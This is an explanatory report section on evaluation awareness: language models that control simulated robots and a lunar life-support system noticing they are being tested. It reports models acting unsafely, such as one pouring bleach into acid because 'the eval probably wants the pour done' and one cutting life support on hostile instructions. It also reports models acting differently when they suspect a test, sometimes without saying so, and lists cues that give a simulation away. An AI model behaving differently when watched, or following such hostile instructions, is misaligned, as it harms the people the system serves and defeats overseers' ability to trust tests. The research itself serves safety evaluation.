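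Language models can also infer that they are being tested without anyone programming them to, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites an early finding that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use better than chance, although the best one did worse than a simple human baseline. This matters for robotics if a language model decides what the robot should do.

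### Bleach, acid and a suspected test

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a November study from the company Convergent Robotics, measured suspicion in models directing a robot arm. Alt gave six models eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks in which the instruction sounded harmless but something in the scene made it dangerous to follow. In one, the robot has a run sheet for making a buffer solution, but the two bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid, which release chlorine when mixed. The only safe response in each task is to decline and tell a person.

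Each task had six versions. In the simplest, the model read a description and advised an imagined robot. Three others also called for a single answer, but one had the model respond as the robot itself, one gave it an image, and one had it answer with a list of robot commands. In the last two, the model worked in a closed loop, using a text log in one and camera images of a simulated arm in the other. Unsafe actions rose from 14% in the simplest version to 47% with the simulated arm. Three models with publicly available weights accounted for the increase, while the three closed models showed no clear change.

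In early versions of the benchmark, the models often suspected a test because the hazard appeared immediately, so Alt put one or two ordinary tasks before each dangerous one. In the final version, the models showed suspicion in 19% of the single-answer episodes with visible reasoning, compared with 6% of the closed-loop ones. They rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, although the camera images weren't photorealistic.

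The hazard only partly explained the models' suspicion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which produced most of the cases, suspected a test in 61% of the dangerous episodes about an imagined robot and 80% of the harmless ones. The question-and-answer format probably looked like a test. Claude Fable 5.2 showed no suspicion in the dangerous tasks, but its developer supplies only summaries of its reasoning. The two GPT models returned too little reasoning to judge.

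These are the shares of dangerous episodes in which the three open models acted unsafely:

| Model | Suspected a test | No stated suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 63% |

In the table, suspicion seems to have made the models more careful. Alt warns that if this pattern holds more widely, tests in simulation will underestimate how often robots act unsafely in use. But he also finds that suspicion does not appear to affect outcomes systematically.

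Much of the gap in unsafe rates comes from the mix of versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected a test in 52% of the chat episodes, where it hardly ever acted unsafely, but in only 19% of the closed-loop ones, where it acted unsafely 64% of the time. If suspicion had no effect within any version, Alt's counts would still give unsafe rates of 28% with suspicion and 37% without, a difference almost two thirds as large as the one observed. By the same calculation, the mix accounts for a similar share of the gap for Kimi K3 and all of it for Qwen3.8-27B. The rest of DeepSeek's gap amounts to eight or nine unsafe episodes out of 255, which differences between the eleven tasks could easily explain.

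A model that suspects it is being tested can also draw the wrong conclusion about what the test rewards. In one bleach episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised that the mixture would release chlorine and that the environment was a simulated test in which refusing might be correct. It then poured, reasoning, "But the eval probably wants the pour done".

### Placeholder names on the Moon

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) identified specific cues that revealed to language models that they were being tested. The study put models in charge of life support for four people in a simulated lunar habitat, mainly to see whether hostile messages could persuade a model to switch the equipment off. The results would be hard to interpret if the model believed the crew was simulated, and in early runs the models did infer this.

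The equipment readings were all zero at the start, and one model reported that the simulation "has not ticked". Timestamps counted up from zero, consecutive readings could have the same timestamp, and the crew had placeholder names. One model identified the simulator from its sensor names. Habdank let the habitat run for a simulated day before handing over control, used calendar dates, made the clock advance with each reading, and gave the crew the names of living astronauts.

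The corrections seemed to work. In 672 episodes, the models' written reports used words such as "simulation" only three times, and never before the hostile messages began. But some models also return their reasoning, and it often used these words before any hostile message arrived:

| Model | Episodes with such a word in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 33 |
| Grok 4.6 | 11 of 140 |
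| GPT-6 Sol | 14 of 69 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25 of 74 |
| Grok 4.7 | 54 of 72 |

A tester who read only the reports would have concluded that no model recognised the simulation. However, the word count is a crude measure of recognition, because a model can mention a simulation without believing it is in one, or fail to mention one it has recognised.

Recognizing a simulation didn't reliably make the models safer. Grok 4.7 mentioned a simulation in five of six episodes both when the system prompt presented the hostile messages as the model's own assignment and when it presented them as coming from a peer. The model cut life support in all six episodes with the assignment prompt and in none with the peer prompt. The source of the messages mattered more than whether the model had called its surroundings a simulation.

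### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Comparing episodes where a model suspects a test with those where it does not can't separate the effect of suspicion from the effect of whatever caused it. Researchers can better isolate the effect of suspicion by changing the suspicion itself. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several such experiments. Altering a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken its sense of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Adding or removing reasoning about a test changed how often models took covert actions. According to *Xeno-Interpretability*, such reasoning can make covert actions rarer.

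Other studies found weaker effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models sometimes said they were being tested, but saying so had little effect on what they did. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, concludes that a model's ability to detect a test can be a poor guide to whether it acts differently because of it. If a model often suspects it is being tested, that is therefore a reason to distrust the test result, but it doesn't show whether the true failure rate is higher or lower. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences. The second possibility is especially relevant to robots, because physical actions such as using a knife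 can't injure anyone in a simulation.

Models can also respond to a suspected test without saying that they suspect one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code in tests but not in normal use. The model sometimes added them without mentioning a test in its reasoning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

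A developer can at least compare how often a model states suspicion in tests and in real use, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. The difference between the two rates is a lower limit on the total variation distance. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated suspicion in 29% of runs with SayDo's simulated arm. If it did so in 1% of runs on a real arm, the distance would be at least 0.28. Alt plans to repeat his experiments on a physical robot, which would supply the real-world rate. Equal rates would be encouraging, but they wouldn't show that the distance is zero.

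More realistic tests can bring rates of evaluation awareness closer to those in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 in simulated deployments. Three measures of evaluation awareness were within 2.6 times their rates in real use, much closer than in traditional handcrafted tests.

### Ordinary perception networks

SayDo and the habitat study both concern language models that direct simulated systems. These models read instructions, and their training text includes discussions of AI tests. A network that finds pedestrians in camera images doesn't read instructions or learn from such text, and it produces no written reasoning to check for mentions of a test. Neither study is evidence that such a network would detect signs of a test.

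Such a network may still process rendered and real images differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained to separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of six open models. Researchers could train a similar classifier to separate rendered frames from recorded ones using a perception network's internal activity. A high score would show that this activity differs between the two kinds of frame, though not that the difference affects the network's output.

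A robot policy can also learn to act differently on real and rendered images if its training data links the look of an image to a particular action. This may have happened in Yang and colleagues' banana experiment, where real images covered one half of the table and rendered images covered the other. The policy may have learned to associate each kind of image with one side. That association would be enough to make it behave differently in a simulator, even if it had no concept of a test.
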